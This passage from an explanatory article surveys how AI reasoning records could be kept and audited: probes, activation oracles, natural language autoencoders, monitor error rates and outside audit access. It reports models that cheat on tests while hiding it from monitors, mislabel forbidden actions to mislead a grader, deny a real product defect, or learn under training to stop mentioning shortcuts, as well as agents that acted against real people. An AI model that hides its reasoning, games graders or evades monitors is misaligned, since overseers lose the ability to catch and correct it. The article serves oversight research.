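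Besides access for third parties, Davies and Bearman want developers to disclose four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how often monitors detect harm, and how much better monitors perform when they can read the reasoning. They found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT capability, as OpenAI has done. This would be especially useful because it could give outsiders some warning before a model is finished. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) treat the issue as one of accountability and argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

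OpenAI's firmest commitments are unilateral. In the system card, the company promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It does not name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. Pachocki says in his essay that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, and he calls for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He told reporters that OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organisations, and some of his colleagues have called for a joint commitment by the leading laboratories.

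## Which intermediate states could be recorded and audited

Outside checks on any of these limits depend on which records the developer has kept. Developers could keep eight kinds of record across the designs that companies sell or researchers have built. Four questions help to compare them.

| Record | Did it influence the result? | Can people understand it? | Is it complete? | Cost to keep and read |
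|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Parts of it may have | Usually | Yes for an autoregressive model; otherwise it is only the last version | Lowest |
| Version history | Deleted text may have | Usually | Yes, if it also shows what was in the model's context at each step | Cheap to keep; several times the final text to read |
| Canvas snapshots | Very likely, since each step starts from the last canvas | Mostly, as guesses at the final text | No, they omit the less likely tokens | 14 times the final text after 14 steps |
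| Token probabilities | In DiffusionGemma they feed the next step; in an ordinary model only the drawn token does | Mostly, for the likely tokens | Nearly, even as a short list | Moderate as a short list; very high in full |
| Hidden vectors | Some must have, but a model can ignore others | Only through tools that make mistakes | Yes, with every layer | Very high to keep, though often recomputable |
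| Branch logs | Merged or selected branches did; others may have swayed a vote | Usually | Only with the discarded branches | One transcript per branch |
| Agent messages | Likely, if the recipient read them before acting | Usually | No, the sender's reasoning is missing | Low per message; high for a large team |
| Actions | They are often the result itself | People can see what happened, but seldom why | Yes, if every action passes through one gateway | Low |

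Auditors cannot establish from a log alone whether an intermediate state influenced the result, because they need to edit the state and rerun the model. The most valuable record is therefore one that lets them restart the run at any point, even if nobody reads it from beginning to end.

### What to save and what to recompute

Text is cheap to store. At four bytes per token, a 4,000-token transcript takes up 16 kilobytes. Hidden vectors are far bulkier. A model with 50 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, produces

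$$50 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 409{,}600 \text{ bytes}$$

for every token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for the same transcript.

A developer that keeps an ordinary model's weights and tokens can recompute any vector later. With other designs, the developer needs to log whatever passes from one step to the next, which is usually much smaller than the full set of vectors. A thousand continuous thoughts of 4,096 numbers each take about 8 megabytes. For DiffusionGemma, the full probabilities for one canvas over 14 steps would take about 1.9 gigabytes, but a list of the eight most likely tokens at each position takes about 170 kilobytes. The model performed just as well when Google DeepMind's audit team restricted it to such a list.

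Recomputing a model's internal vectors doesn't always reproduce them exactly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a toy experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave odd or even numbers depending partly on small numerical differences in the computation. The result didn't seem to reproduce on the public API at all. When a log fixes the tokens, such differences can't change the text, so the recomputed vectors should stay close to the originals. Continuous thoughts have no tokens to fix, so small errors could grow from one thought to the next. Developers should therefore save continuous thoughts when the model produces them.

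### Three tools for reading vectors

A saved vector is only a list of numbers, so an auditor needs a tool to turn it into evidence.

| Tool | Input | Output | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One vector | A score for one property chosen in advance | Labelled examples |
| Activation oracle | One or more vectors and a question | An answer in words | Questions with known answers |
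| Natural language autoencoder | One vector | A description in words, with no question asked | Rebuilding the vector from the description |

A linear probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. This is so little work that a developer can run a probe on every token. Probes have even detected planted immoral reasoning in continuous thoughts.

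Probes' error rates vary with the task. Bakker and Anwar gave a small reasoning model harmful requests, cut off its reasoning at various points and let it continue. A probe predicted from the last vector before each cut whether the response would be safe. On one set of requests, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe responses and its accuracy on unsafe ones, was 71.4%. An AI monitor that read the same partial reasoning scored 63.8%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this task.

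Even a better probe's flag would be weak evidence that a run is unsafe. If the probe correctly classifies 80% of safe responses and 80% of unsafe ones, and one run in 1,000 is unsafe, it will raise about 200 false alarms for each unsafe run. It could still help reviewers decide which runs to examine more closely.

Activation oracles can answer questions that nobody planned for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to accept saved vectors as part of its prompt. The prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each vector and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The software scales each saved vector and adds it to the oracle's own vector at the placeholder. Training used about a million examples and took 10 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

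The researchers also tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Another model secretly decoded and followed an instruction in its prompt, and there the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. These are good results for information that appears nowhere in readable text, but the oracle still got the word wrong about four times out of five, and it does not flag uncertain answers. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that never looks inside the model did better.

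A question can also introduce an idea into an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to ten points. One oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks.

Their main tool, the natural language autoencoder, avoids the question altogether. It consists of two models. One turns a vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small error, which the researchers report as

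$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method has already revealed information missing from transcripts. In tests before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a label to say that it hadn't. The descriptions of its hidden vectors mentioned a presumed grader and described the label as a way to mislead it, although the model had written nothing about a grader or misleading one.

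The missing 20% to 40% still matters, because it could include a concealed intention. If that intention accounted for 1% of the variation in the vectors, leaving it out of every description would lower this score by only about 0.01, so training would do little to correct the omission.

### When a fluent translation is wrong

The descriptions are believable, but they contain false claims at a substantial rate that doesn't fall with further training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description contained the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The errors often follow this pattern, where the subject is right but a detail is invented.

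Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could catch that mistake by looking at the text, but they have no text against which to check a claim about what the model intended. The researchers also partly shaped the style of the descriptions, because they began training with summaries by another Claude model that they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

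Some quick checks help identify which claims in a description are true. Broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true.

A stronger check is to intervene on the state. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its vector at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's own vector:

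$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the rabbit disappeared from the verses, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some verses were garbled.

Adding a mouse-like vector might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. The toy experiment with odd and even numbers is a better test. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a rule that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the rule. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, odd numbers became much more common. A random vector had less effect.

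A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the relevant information may be in another layer or spread over many tokens. A successful one supports only the specific claim the researchers edited, not the rest of the description. Auditors should therefore treat these translations as leads to investigate.

*Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying much more heavily on translation. The system moves a model's reasoning about safety into vectors, where attackers can't read it, and has the model turn the vectors back into text for authorised supervisors. The decoded text is meant to resemble the written step that the vectors replaced. That resemblance doesn't show that the vectors led the model to refuse a request, and the model being audited still writes its own audit record.

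Their figures also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to keep the safety reasoning in text but hide it from attackers. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 76.3% of the time when attackers could read its safety reasoning, and 25.9% when the same kind of reasoning was hidden from them. Hiding the text thus provides much of the protection and lets auditors read the original words. The model could still copy something harmful from the hidden text into its answer, and preventing that is the other reason for the proposal.

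### Who would read the record

A 256-token canvas refined in 14 steps yields 256 × 14 = 3,584 tokens of snapshots, before counting any alternatives. For someone who reads 250 words a minute, with three words to every four tokens, the reading times are roughly these:

| Material for one canvas | Tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text | 256 | 46 seconds |
| One token per position at every step | 3,584 | 11 minutes |
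| Eight candidates per position at every step | 28,672 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| A 500-token description of one vector per position at every step | 1,792,000 | 90 hours |

The last row assumes that somebody trains a natural language autoencoder for the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token even in an ordinary transcript if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

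Speed makes the problem worse. At 1,500 finished tokens a second, DiffusionGemma would produce 21,000 snapshot tokens a second on one chip. About 3,800 people would have to read nonstop to keep up with the snapshots, and 270 to keep up with the finished text alone. AI monitors therefore have to read first and select extracts for people to read.

This weakens the claim that humans oversee these systems. Reviewers who read only extracts judge only the cases another AI system has chosen. If that system misses 30% of the misconduct, they won't find it by reading the extracts carefully. An extract can also mislead by leaving out the line that explains it, so reviewers need access to the full record behind each one.

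Reviewers can estimate how much misconduct the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the runs it cleared. If they find none in $n$ runs, they can be about 95% confident that the rate among cleared runs is below $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000. For rare misconduct, planting known examples and counting how many the monitor finds is more practical, though planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

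A company can still reasonably say that people oversee its systems if those people decide what the monitors look for and regularly measure what the monitors miss. If people only respond to alerts, it would be more accurate to say that AI does the overseeing and people review some of its findings.

### What happens when training grades the record

A perfectly preserved record can still lose its value if training rewards or punishes what it contains. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open talk of such shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of them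 in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Anyone who tracked suspicious language would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

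In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, though it comes from only two runs. A model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by not writing about cheating, and training reinforces whichever works.

OpenAI encountered the same danger in 2025, although in *CoT Monitoring* mild training against a monitor made agents more capable and better aligned. Developers can't easily tell when such training has become too strong, because it changes the reasoning they would check.

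Hiding the reasoning from the grader is sensible but doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that grading only the outputs can still obscure the reasoning. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Diffusion models may be especially exposed to the first effect because their snapshots are drafts of the text that training grades.

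Likewise, if a developer trains a model to score well on a probe, the model may learn to change its vectors in ways the probe doesn't detect. In a post on oversight risks, Taylor recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources out of training. The held-out sources should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Bakker and Anwar reward the reasoning directly in their monitor-free training. For each question $x$, the model makes $n$ attempts, each with its own reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. Apart from an adjustment for length, each attempt earns

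$$r_i = \log \frac{P(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P(o_i \mid x, z_k)}.$$

Suppose the model makes two attempts, and the first attempt's output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 50%, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the output is equally likely after either attempt's reasoning, the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given text, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

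The effects were large in two of the damaged models. One had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding model: cheating solutions that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-service model: denies a real product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer-service model: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

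Multiplying the figures gives a drop in undetected cheating from about 85 to 17 in 100 solutions, and in undetected denials from about 34 to 2 in 100 cases. False alarms on the coding tasks rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because a model that the researchers rewarded simply for writing more had 3.9% of its cheating caught.

Much of the coding model's improvement came from cheating less often, because its reasoning shifted towards kinds that already led to correct programs. The cheating that remained was also easier to see.

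These results don't contradict Google's finding, because Google's penalty discouraged mentioning shortcuts, while this reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, whatever it mentions. But nobody has shown that the gains persist after further training or in a model that actively tries to evade monitors, and the method would need a lot of compute for agents that take many steps. Reasoning can also be informative in the mathematical sense and still be hard for a person to follow.

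*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three training methods for the same purpose. In one, a fixed AI judge grades the model. The researchers check the results with three other monitors, which is sensible because a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming easier for anyone else to read.

To apply such a reward to a diffusion model, developers would have to reward the early snapshots of the canvas. The last snapshots are almost identical to the output, so they would score well without revealing anything about how the model produced it.

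### Actions as a floor

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed all these sources of evidence for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, drawing on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They conclude that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken without effective intervention, and they identify more than twenty ways this could happen. AISI adds that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

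The team doesn't expect methods for inspecting the model's internals to make up for the loss yet. According to Taylor, simple probes are starting to appear in production, but more advanced techniques are still too experimental for broad use where safety depends on them. That seems right, given how often the oracles and autoencoders produce fabricated output.

Monitoring actions provides the same minimum level of oversight whether a model reasons in text, on a canvas or in vectors, because sending a file or deleting a database leaves a trace in every case. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents. An investigation found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

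Recording actions guarantees only limited oversight, however. In that case, the team noticed only after the data had started leaving. Actions are also convincing evidence only when they are plainly harmful. A model that underperforms on purpose may act exactly as a weaker model would, and a single biased diagnosis looks like any other diagnosis.

### What outside auditors would need

The third-party access that Davies and Bearman propose would be a good start, but auditors can answer only some of their questions by reading the reasoning text.

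| What the auditor wants to know | What access it takes |
|---|---|
| Is the record complete? | Logs that the developer can't quietly change, and a list of what it discards |
| Do the monitors work? | Raw reasoning, and test cases in which the auditor knows the truth |
| Did a state influence the result? | Permission to edit saved states and rerun the same model on the same software |
| Do the vectors contain something the text omits? | Hidden vectors from layers that the auditor chooses |
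| Has training spoiled the record? | A list of what training graded, and earlier versions of the model |

Log completeness is partly a solved problem. A developer can calculate a short fingerprint for each log entry from the entry and the previous fingerprint, then send the latest one to the auditor. If anyone later alters or removes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The auditor can hold a fingerprint without seeing any private data. The method can't detect what the developer never logged, so the auditor also has to inspect the logging software.

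Most of the other rows require more access than the public API gives. Anyone can use the test sets that Guan and colleagues published, but not on the raw reasoning of the leading closed models. The failed attempt to reproduce the odd-and-even experiment shows that reruns have to take place on the developer's set-up. Developers could allow supervised reruns on their own machines without handing over the weights.

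The choice of layer to record can affect what an audit finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model that its makers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause without access to the training data. The researchers trained that autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network. Explanations from autoencoders for a layer two thirds of the way through didn't mention the grading system, so an auditor who received vectors only from that layer might have missed the cause.

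An auditor with access to earlier versions of the model could test directly for the problem that Google found. The auditor could give an early and a late version the same tasks, use their actions and outputs to count the shortcuts each one takes, and then count how many of those shortcuts each one mentions in its reasoning. If the mentions fall much faster than the shortcuts between the two versions, training has probably damaged the record.
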